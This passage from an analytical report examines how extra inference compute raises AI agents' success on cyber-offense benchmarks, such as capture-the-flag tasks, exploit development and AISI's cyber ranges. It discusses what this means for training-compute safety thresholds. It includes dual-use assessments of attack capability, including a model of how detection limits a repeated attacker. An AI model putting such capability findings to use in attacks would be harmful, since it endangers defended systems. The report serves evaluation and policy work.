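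The curves also differ in where they flatten. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget, as were all ten on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, by the lenient standard described earlier. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones mostly kept improving.

The cyber results are only suggestive because AISI collected them earlier under a separate protocol, with larger token budgets and always with oracle feedback. Only four of the twelve models appear in both the cyber and non-cyber tests. More models might also have kept improving on FrontierMath with 50 million tokens.

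For tasks of average difficulty, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that the newest models were about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to solve a capture-the-flag task in at least two attempts. The difference was 63 points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve, the newest models also needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, compared with two-thirds as many on TerminalBench and four-fifths on SWE-Bench Pro. Part of the cyber advantage may come from the choice of models, since only the cyber tests included Mythos Preview.

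### How the starting point changes the ranking

TerminalBench's score in the table barely rises, but its compute budget grew by only 37 percent, while HealthBench's grew more than 600-fold. When gains are measured per tenfold increase in compute, TerminalBench ranks second instead of third, not far behind FrontierMath. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a 37 percent increase to a tenfold one.

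TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, with limits from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours and a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted this range to 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. For SWE-Bench Pro, the converted range was 473,000 to 16 million tokens. They used the upper end of each range as the baseline for measuring gains, so most of the improvement on both benchmarks could have come at budgets below these baselines.

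AISI's July report on this research starts from a smaller budget. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks and about 22 percent on mathematics and academic tasks, with Humanity's Last Exam capped at 5 million tokens.

AISI does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but the 22 percent figure must be relative. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 11.9 points over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, so they cannot have risen by 22 points over the part of that range above 1 million. The FrontierMath results also fit a relative figure well, since a gain of 11.7 points to a final average of 62.5 percent is a relative improvement of about 23 percent. If the software figure is relative too, the gain was roughly 13 points, given final averages of about 66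 percent.

Software and mathematics gain about equally when the token budget is raised from 1 million. When it is raised from the upper end of published budgets, FrontierMath gains nine times as much as TerminalBench and more than 40 times as much as SWE-Bench Pro. An evaluator needs the second comparison to decide whether to extend an existing test, but it is a poor guide to which fields respond to inference compute.

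Cyber tasks can't be placed in either ranking because the paper gives no comparable gain for them. The closest figure is the 8 percent of AISI's tasks that models solved only with more than 10 million tokens. That figure counts tasks that at least one model solved, while the others are averages over all attempts. AISI's earlier work with Irregular found that success on its cyber tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so the gain on those tasks also depends on how many times the budget doubles.

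### Feedback and the division of a budget

McFadyen and colleagues also studied how feedback affects repeated submissions and whether one long attempt does better than several short ones, but they left cyber tasks out of both analyses.

Letting a model submit again within the same attempt helped on all five other benchmarks. Averaged over runs with and without feedback, the gains ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Oracle feedback also made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

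On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, models made 90 percent of these gains within three or four submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, they needed 12 or 13. On TerminalBench, they needed 5 when told whether each submission was correct and 14 when not told, so this feedback seems to have helped them decide when to try a different approach.

The researchers stopped an attempt when another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. This rule ended 31 percent of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts with feedback, while only 0.3 percent ran out of tokens. A larger token budget could hardly have helped the attempts that the rule ended, because the models had stopped producing new answers. The paper does not list this rule among the similarities between the cyber and non-cyber protocols, so the cyber agents may have been freer to continue.

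Faulty tests may also have limited the SWE-Bench Pro scores. The models averaged 67 percent on 100 of its tasks, and OpenAI estimates that only about 70 percent of the tasks in the full set are sound. The two percentages may be close partly by coincidence, since a model can pass some broken tasks, and OpenAI reports scores as high as 80.3 percent on the full public set.

In the second analysis, the researchers compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that used the same number of tokens in total. The ten counted as a success if any of them was correct.

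| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Total budget at which ten do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

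Separate attempts helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only writes an answer. On the other three, an agent has to build on its earlier work over many steps, and an attempt with a tenth of the budget may end before it makes useful progress. Newer models also gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of them did better with one long attempt even at the largest budget.

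The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably too high, because counting the best of ten attempts favours those the judge overrated. This weakens McFadyen and colleagues' argument that the judge's errors cancel out because they go in both directions. The judge overrated 17 percent of the answers the researchers checked by more than 0.2. If these errors were independent, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one of ten answers was overrated by that much. The errors clustered on certain tasks, so the true figure is lower, but some of the gain is likely to be noise. Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, since its judge almost never accepted a wrong answer.

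Capture-the-flag tasks resemble TerminalBench in that an agent types commands and sees what they do. One long attempt may therefore work better than several shorter ones until the budget reaches several million tokens. Nobody has published a test of this on AISI's tasks.

### Attack and defense compared

*Beyond Success Rate* (July 2026) compares attack and defense, using the same agent software for both. The researchers tested attack with 39 Cybench tasks and defense with BOTS v1, a public exercise from the log-search company Splunk. In BOTS v1, an agent searches computer logs to answer 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Each model tried every task and question three times.

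DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open model, solved 76.1 percent of the Cybench attack tasks with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent with a limit of $2.10. On the defensive questions, it earned 73.0 percent of the points with a limit of $2.10 and 73.9 percent with a limit of $4.20. The researchers conclude that extra compute helps much less with defensive investigations than with attacks.

The two comparisons used different methods. For Cybench, the researchers ran the model once with the higher limit, then counted every success that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. For the defensive questions, they ran the model separately with each limit. The difference of 0.9 points has a 95 percent interval from −4.9 to +6.9, so it is compatible with a noticeable gain or loss.

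Doubling the defensive limit from $2.10 to $4.20 did not increase spending either. The run with the higher limit cost $39.29 in total, compared with $43.50 for the other. Most attempts must have ended before reaching even the lower limit. A separate cap of 250 messages cut off 14 of the 93 attempts in the $4.20 run, compared with 8 in the other. Because the agent did not use the larger allowance, the experiment does not show what it would have achieved by using it.

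The paper also applies the $0.80 cutoff to finished runs on both benchmarks, which makes the comparison fairer. The table leaves out DeepSeek v4 Pro because its Cybench run had a $0.75 limit.

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 to $2.10 | Gain | Defensive questions, $0.80 to $2.10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.4% | 10.3 | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 18.8 | 91.3% to 93.9% | 2.6 |
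| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 2.6 | 74.1% to 81.0% | 6.9 |

GPT-5.5, by contrast, gained more on defense. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each gained more on the benchmark where they started further from a perfect score. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash started from similar scores on the two benchmarks and still gained on only one. The conclusion that attack responds more to compute therefore depends mostly on one model.

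The researchers suggest that extra money on Cybench pays for more experiments and more chances to recover from a false start. On the defensive questions, it often pays for further searches after the agent has overlooked the important evidence. That would explain the DeepSeek result without any difference in how answers are checked. Both benchmarks compare the agent's answer with a known one, and the defensive exercise also shows the agent that an answer is wrong by giving a hint.

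Refusals complicate comparisons between models. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench attempts, so it scored zero, but it earned 88.4 percent of the points on the defensive questions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the 117 and scored 9.4 percent. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model scored 87.2 percent, although other things may have changed between the two runs. An agent that refuses at once gains nothing from a larger budget, so its curve would be flat regardless of its skill. This problem does not affect DeepSeek v4 Flash, which never refused.

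Data leakage can also flatten a curve, because a model that has memorized an answer needs almost no compute to give it. When the researchers gave models only the defensive questions, with no logs or tools, GPT-5.5 still scored 54.9 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 50.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.1 percent. Much of Opus 4.8's high score at $0.80 may therefore come from memorization. The researchers did not report this test for DeepSeek v4 Flash, or a similar one for Cybench, which is also public.

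### Better checks or more room to search

These differences have two plausible explanations. A good check lets a system recognise success, and a task with room to search gives extra attempts or steps something new to find. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, offer a way to separate them. When a system chooses one of several candidate answers,

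chance of a correct submission = chance that at least one candidate is correct × chance of choosing a correct one when there is one

More search can raise the share of tasks for which the system generates a correct candidate, and a better check raises how often it then picks one. If 60 percent of tasks have a correct candidate and the system picks one in half of those cases, it solves 30 percent of the tasks. A perfect check would raise that to 60 percent, and only more or better candidates could raise it further.

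The October study tested five low-cost models on mathematics, programming, work in simulated apps and command-line tasks, but not on cyber. Each model wrote three programs for each programming problem, giving 500 sets of three. In 457 sets, at least one program was correct. When the same model read all three programs and chose one, it chose a correct program in 376 sets. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave a correct program in 453 sets and cost less.

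The 77 extra successes are weaker evidence for better checks than they seem, because most of them are explained by the model often failing to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have given 437 correct submissions, so the public examples added only 16.

Mathematics problems have no public examples to run. When the model chose among three answers, with the same fallback, it was correct in 186 of 292 sets. Taking the most common answer was correct in 182, a difference that could be due to chance. One model, Qwen3-Next, produced a correct candidate for 38 of 60 problems but submitted a correct answer for only 30. *Large Language Monkeys* found a much wider gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it, with thousands of attempts per problem.

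The programming results also show that a check helps more when a model has more room to improve. When the models wrote two programs and submitted the one that passed more public examples, GLM-5's score rose from 66 to 81 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stayed at 99 percent because its first program was almost always correct.

In the simulated apps, none of the methods for using extra compute improved the average result. Actions had lasting effects, as they do for an intruder in a live network, so an agent could compare several plans but carry out only one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 78 to 55 successes out of 160 when it regularly stopped to review its work. Results for some other models are weak evidence about the value of planning because the planning process itself had failures. MiniMax M2.5, for example, had them on 159 of 160 tasks, often before it had taken any action.

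A nearly perfect check achieves little when correct solutions are very rare, as the Erdős benchmark shows. With $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, most with larger budgets, which raised the number solved to five and brought total spending above $220,000. The three additional solutions each cost more than $300, so the original limit would have excluded them. But 172 attempts at the remaining problems produced no solutions. Having to write proofs in Lean may have prevented some solutions, since a model can find a good argument and still exhaust its budget while formalising it.

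The software benchmarks show a similar contrast. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both use unit tests, yet all six models were still improving at the largest budget on TerminalBench, while most of the curves on SWE-Bench Pro were nearly flat. The type of check cannot explain this difference, although the quality of the individual tests might. A larger budget without feedback still raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 8.3 points, even though models had no tools to test their answers.

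AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, cyber and mathematics. That fits the flat curve on HealthBench, but it doesn't account for how much progress a model has left to make. Cyber tasks seem to favour extra compute for both reasons, because flags and crashes let an agent recognise many of its successes, and long attacks leave room for further progress at budgets where the models on SWE-Bench Pro had stopped finding new answers.

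Comparing fields cannot show how much each explanation contributes because, as Yang and colleagues warn, difficulty, feedback and the type of task all change together between fields. A clearer test keeps the tasks fixed and changes only the check or the feedback. Yang and colleagues did this with the programming candidates, and McFadyen and colleagues did it on Humanity's Last Exam, but neither experiment included cyber tasks.

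## Whether inference can replace training compute on cyber tasks

Extra inference compute raises success on many cyber tasks, but a model with more training can use the extra compute too. Inference compute can replace training only if it lets a less-trained model match a more-trained one.

### How to measure an exchange rate

A researcher would need several models whose training compute is known, and would test each of them on the same tasks with many budgets. This gives one curve per model, showing how success rises with inference compute. The researcher then picks a success rate and reads off the budget at which each model reaches it. These budgets form a curve of equal performance. For two models,

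exchange rate = log₁₀(smaller model's tokens / larger model's tokens) / log₁₀(larger model's training compute / smaller model's training compute)

In an invented example, the larger model has ten times the training compute of the smaller one.

| Success rate | Larger model | Smaller model | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 tokens | 2 million tokens | 1.0 |
| 40% | 1 million tokens | 30 million tokens | 1.5 |
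| 70% | 20 million tokens | Never | None |

To reach a 40 percent success rate, the smaller model needs 30 times as many tokens as the larger one, so about 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference makes up for one order of magnitude less training compute. The smaller model never reaches 70 percent on any token budget, so more inference can't replace training compute at that level.

Tokens are an imperfect unit, because a larger model does more computation for each one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) counts about two operations per token for each parameter (a number that training adjusts). Under the standard training recipe, the number of parameters grows with roughly the square root of training compute, so the larger model in the example would have about 3.2 times as many. The smaller model's 30 million tokens would then take as much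 computation as 9.5 million of the larger model's. The rate at 40 percent is therefore about 1.0 in operations, compared with 1.5 in tokens.

Roberts and colleagues had suitable data for this measurement, from 106 models trained at 12 levels of compute spanning three orders of magnitude. They fitted formulas that predict pass@k from model size, training data and the number of samples. They found that a developer who plans to sample a model many times should train a smaller model on far more data than is usually recommended. Two models with the same training compute can therefore gain different amounts from the same inference budget. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple, such as arithmetic and recalling facts.

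Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much training compute inference can replace on cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues come closest. They report capture-the-flag results for ten models on budgets up to 50 million tokens, but not the models' training compute.

### Estimates from science and mathematics

The closest measurement is the GPQA-diamond comparison mentioned earlier. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or 1.2 by the comparison's own token counts. Ruiloba Portilla did this work as a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

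The analysis sorted published test runs into bands by estimated training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide. It grouped the runs in each band by the number of tokens used, averaged the ten best scores in each group, and compared where the resulting curves crossed 70 percent. Because it did not vary the token budget of a single model, the runs with few tokens and those with many may come from models that also differ in age and training method.

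The bands also make the rate uncertain, because a model from one band could have between 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude more training compute than a model from the other. A gap of 1.2 orders of magnitude in tokens could therefore mean a rate between 0.8 and 2.3. The token counts also seem to be totals for the whole test of 198 questions. If so, the models with more training used at most about 560 tokens per question and those with less used at most about 8,100, while cyber attempts often use millions.

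A cleaner comparison in the same analysis is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had about nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate of these gains uses only two settings of reasoning effort.

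If the larger model gains faster, the smaller one needs a growing multiple of the larger one's tokens to keep up. The larger gpt-oss model tended to gain faster on harder benchmarks. This suggests that inference substitutes for training least effectively on hard, long tasks, whereas Ruiloba Portilla concludes that it substitutes most effectively on them.

The rate can also depend on the kind of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an estimate that Toby Ord made from OpenAI's charts of o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord infers that matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning,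 a rate of 0.5. Epoch AI is cautious about the figure because OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes and better algorithms can change the slope. Even so, the estimates for science questions and mathematics differ almost threefold.

### More compute or a larger task

Newer models use more tokens partly because they can complete longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from inference scaling by expressing an AI's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. If a task takes a person ten times as long and costs the AI ten times as much, the share stays the same and the extra spending reflects only a larger task. Redwood Research counts an improvement as inference scaling only when it comes from spending a larger share.

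The time horizons that AISI measured seem to reflect both longer tasks and inference scaling in Redwood's sense. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. The budget per hour of expert work therefore rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. The twentyfold increase in budget combines a sevenfold increase in task length with about a threefold increase in tokens per hour of expert work, which is the inference scaling. This split is approximate because agents often finish with tokens to spare.

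Redwood Research expects easy-to-check fields to have a wide range of budgets where returns are poor but still significant. In its example, eight times the compute doubles the time horizon. At that rate, twenty times the compute would lengthen the horizon less than threefold. AISI's models did much better than that, so they probably had not yet reached that range.

To make up for less training, a weaker model has to use more inference compute on the same task, which is inference scaling by this definition. Evidence that a strong model can use 50 million tokens on a long task does not show that a weaker model could do the task with 500 million.

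An attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, while an expert who charged $100 an hour would cost about $2,000 for the 20 hours of work. An attacker could make more than 20 attempts for less than the expert's fee. But Opus 4.6 never completed the range in AISI's tests, so those attempts might all fail.

### Weaker models with larger budgets

Some cheap models come close to stronger ones on capture-the-flag tasks. On Cybench, a higher spending cap brought DeepSeek v4 Flash to within about 8 percentage points of GPT-5.5. According to *Beyond Success Rate*, it made about 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. Because of this extra work, it cost about 25 percent more per solved challenge than GPT-5.5. Each additional challenge it solved under the higher cap cost about four and a half times its average cost per solved challenge under the lower cap.

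The price advantage was much larger in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, which would pay for about 45 DeepSeek attempts. AISI did not test whether 45 attempts would let DeepSeek solve tasks that only a stronger model had solved.

With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The open models still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks. This suggests that the open models gained about as much from extra tokens as those closed models did. To measure how much inference can replace training compute, AISI would have had to give a weaker model a larger budget than a stronger one.

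GLM-5.2 did less well on The Last Ones. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32, then stalled. Judging by the first 11 steps alone, the two models need about the same inference compute. On the later steps, there may be no amount of extra inference compute that would let GLM-5.2 catch up. AISI could not tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long attack. A larger token budget might still get models past some stalls, since AISI thinks performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

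Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, got further. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 on average and completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable had completed the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

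The gap was wider in exploit development. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's result is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 7 percent, so repeated attempts might still produce some successes.

In ExploitGym, more time barely helped Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours. Wang and colleagues also report how much the models' successes overlap, which allows a rough test of whether separate attempts by weaker models can match a stronger one. With one attempt per flaw each, the five models other than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited 61 flaws between them. GPT-5.4, the best of the five, exploited 54 alone, and Mythos Preview exploited 157. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together exploited all but four of the 61. Pooling the weaker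 models' attempts therefore closed little of the gap, though many attempts by one weaker model could give a different result.

On Zero Energy, the hardest range, AISI found that two newer models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Epoch AI says further training has also let models solve other agent tasks that earlier models could not solve with any amount of inference compute.

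### A rate that changes with the budget

Because newer models gain more from each increase in tokens, a model that trails at a small budget may fall further behind at a large one. In AISI's published results, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours as its budget grew from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. If its horizon followed a power law between those points, the model would need roughly 16 million tokens to reach the two-hour horizon that the best models have with 2.5 million, about six times as many.

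If the same power law continued, the recent model would need about 400 million tokens to reach the 14-hour horizon that the best models reach with 50 million, or eight times as many. The difference between six and eight is small, and the eight is an extrapolation. The calculation also assumes that the recent model's horizon doesn't level off before it reaches 14 hours.

These are multiples between generations of models, not exchange rates, because AISI does not give the models' training compute.

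### What else differs between the models

Most leading developers do not disclose training compute. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that outside estimates can be wrong by enough to change the rate considerably. If a model thought to have used 10 times as much training compute as another had actually used 30 times as much, a measured rate of 1.5 would fall to about 1.0.

Security training can matter more than the total amount of training. In *CT0*, a small model trained for security got 21.1 percent of the guided Cybench steps right, compared with 7.6 percent for the open model it was built from. A compressed general-purpose model about seven times its size scored 8.2 percent. Zhuo and colleagues saw a similar advantage from training on CTF records. Someone comparing such a model with a general one might credit inference compute with an advantage that came from the security training.

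Refusals distort comparisons in the other direction, because a strong model that refuses most tasks can look weaker than a cheap model that refuses none. This happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for the Kimi K3 comparison, which removes much of this distortion.

The agent software varies too. Wang and colleagues paired most models with their developers' own coding tools and gave Mythos Preview an extra file of instructions. AISI did little to optimise its setup for the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Better software for a weaker model could shift its whole curve, and an analyst unaware of the change would calculate a different exchange rate between inference and training compute, even though the model's training compute was the same.

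### Private copies and live systems

The 2023 estimate that inference could replace three orders of magnitude of training compute was for tasks where results are easy to check and failures have minor consequences. The second condition holds for someone searching for a flaw in a private copy of a program and for an agent in ExploitGym.

On a monitored live system, a failed try may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, and defenders notice a failed attempt with chance *d* and end the operation. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with chance

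*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

If defenders notice no failures, *d* is zero and the model is certain to succeed eventually. If they notice 10 percent of failures, a model that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts gets in about 9 percent of the time, while a model that succeeds on 10 percent gets in about 53 percent of the time. The weaker model cannot reach 53 percent however many attempts it makes. On a private copy of the target, it could match the stronger model by making about ten times as many attempts. Noticed failures limit success much as wrongly accepted answers do when a verifier is faulty.

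Extra compute can still help if the attacker uses it before interacting with the live system. For a widely used program, the attacker may be able to do most of the work on a copy. A company's network is much harder to copy, and the attacker may not know how it is arranged until they are inside.

AISI's ranges fall between the two cases. In their assessment of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI note that The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, does not penalise actions that would set off alerts, and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. Agents can therefore retry more freely than on a defended network, so the range probably overstates how much extra tokens would help there.

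The results from Zero Energy are more relevant to real networks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the two models succeeded. But the newer models' success doesn't show whether a weaker model could have matched them with more inference compute.

### What this means for safety thresholds

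The EU has a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and oversight above 10²².

Forethought offers a rule of thumb for how far inference could lift a model past such a limit, based on the board-game results and the 2023 estimates:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

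The rule accounts for Forethought's example of a 10²⁴ model that performs like a 10²⁷ one, since using 10,000 times the inference compute has the same effect as adding 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. Making up for one order of magnitude of training compute therefore takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute, the same as the GPQA estimate.

The rates give similar answers over short distances and very different ones over long distances.

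| Where the rate comes from | Orders of inference per order of training | Extra inference to replace one order | Extra inference to replace three orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.2 | 15 times | About 3,400 times |
| GPQA-diamond | 1.4 | About 25 times | About 16,000 times |
| Cheap checking, 2023 estimate | 2.0 | 100 times | 1 million times |

If an ordinary attempt costs $10, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute with inference would cost $150 to $1,000 per attempt. Replacing three orders of magnitude would cost $34,000 to $10 million per attempt. The rates for Hex and GPQA may not hold that far, since Epoch AI says the trade-off usually works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

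A borrowed rate can still be useful as a rough guide, because regulators have no measured rate for cyber tasks and ignoring inference would mean assuming that it cannot replace any training compute. A cautious regulator could use a low rate, such as the one from Hex, which assumes that inference replaces the most training compute. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in inference would replace about 1.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, so a rule meant to cover models that perform like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would have to start at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla similarly argues that training thresholds remain useful but should allow for gains from inference.

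The rate at which inference replaces training compute on these tasks may not apply to cyber offense, because none of them resembles a long attack. Hex has fixed rules and a fully visible board, and GPQA only requires the model to answer questions. Neither measures when a weaker model stops making progress on an exploit, or what happens when a failed step alerts someone. Forethought itself names plateaus as the main limit on replacing training with inference. The Hex figure is nevertheless used well beyond games, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses it to introduce inference scaling in language models.

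If the rate at which inference substitutes for training compute was measured on other tasks, it can overstate the danger from a model that stops improving with more inference before it can write a working exploit. It can also understate the danger from a small model trained heavily on security tasks.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, models needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent in April 2025 and about 5 million in December, and the cost of reaching that score fell to roughly a third. If the estimated trend holds for cyber tasks, an attack that is ten times too expensive today would become affordable in 12 to 17 months. The estimate is based on benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on them.

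Forethought points out that including inference in the threshold would make the rule depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, which is harder to regulate. As an alternative, it considers a lower training threshold for models trained to make good use of extra inference compute.

Regulators can also set thresholds on measured ability, but the result depends on the test budget. AISI warns that a larger token budget alone could push a model over such a threshold. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting capability over a range of budgets. A borrowed exchange rate between training and inference compute seems good enough for deciding which models to test this way, if the margin is wide, but it is too uncertain to clear an untested model.
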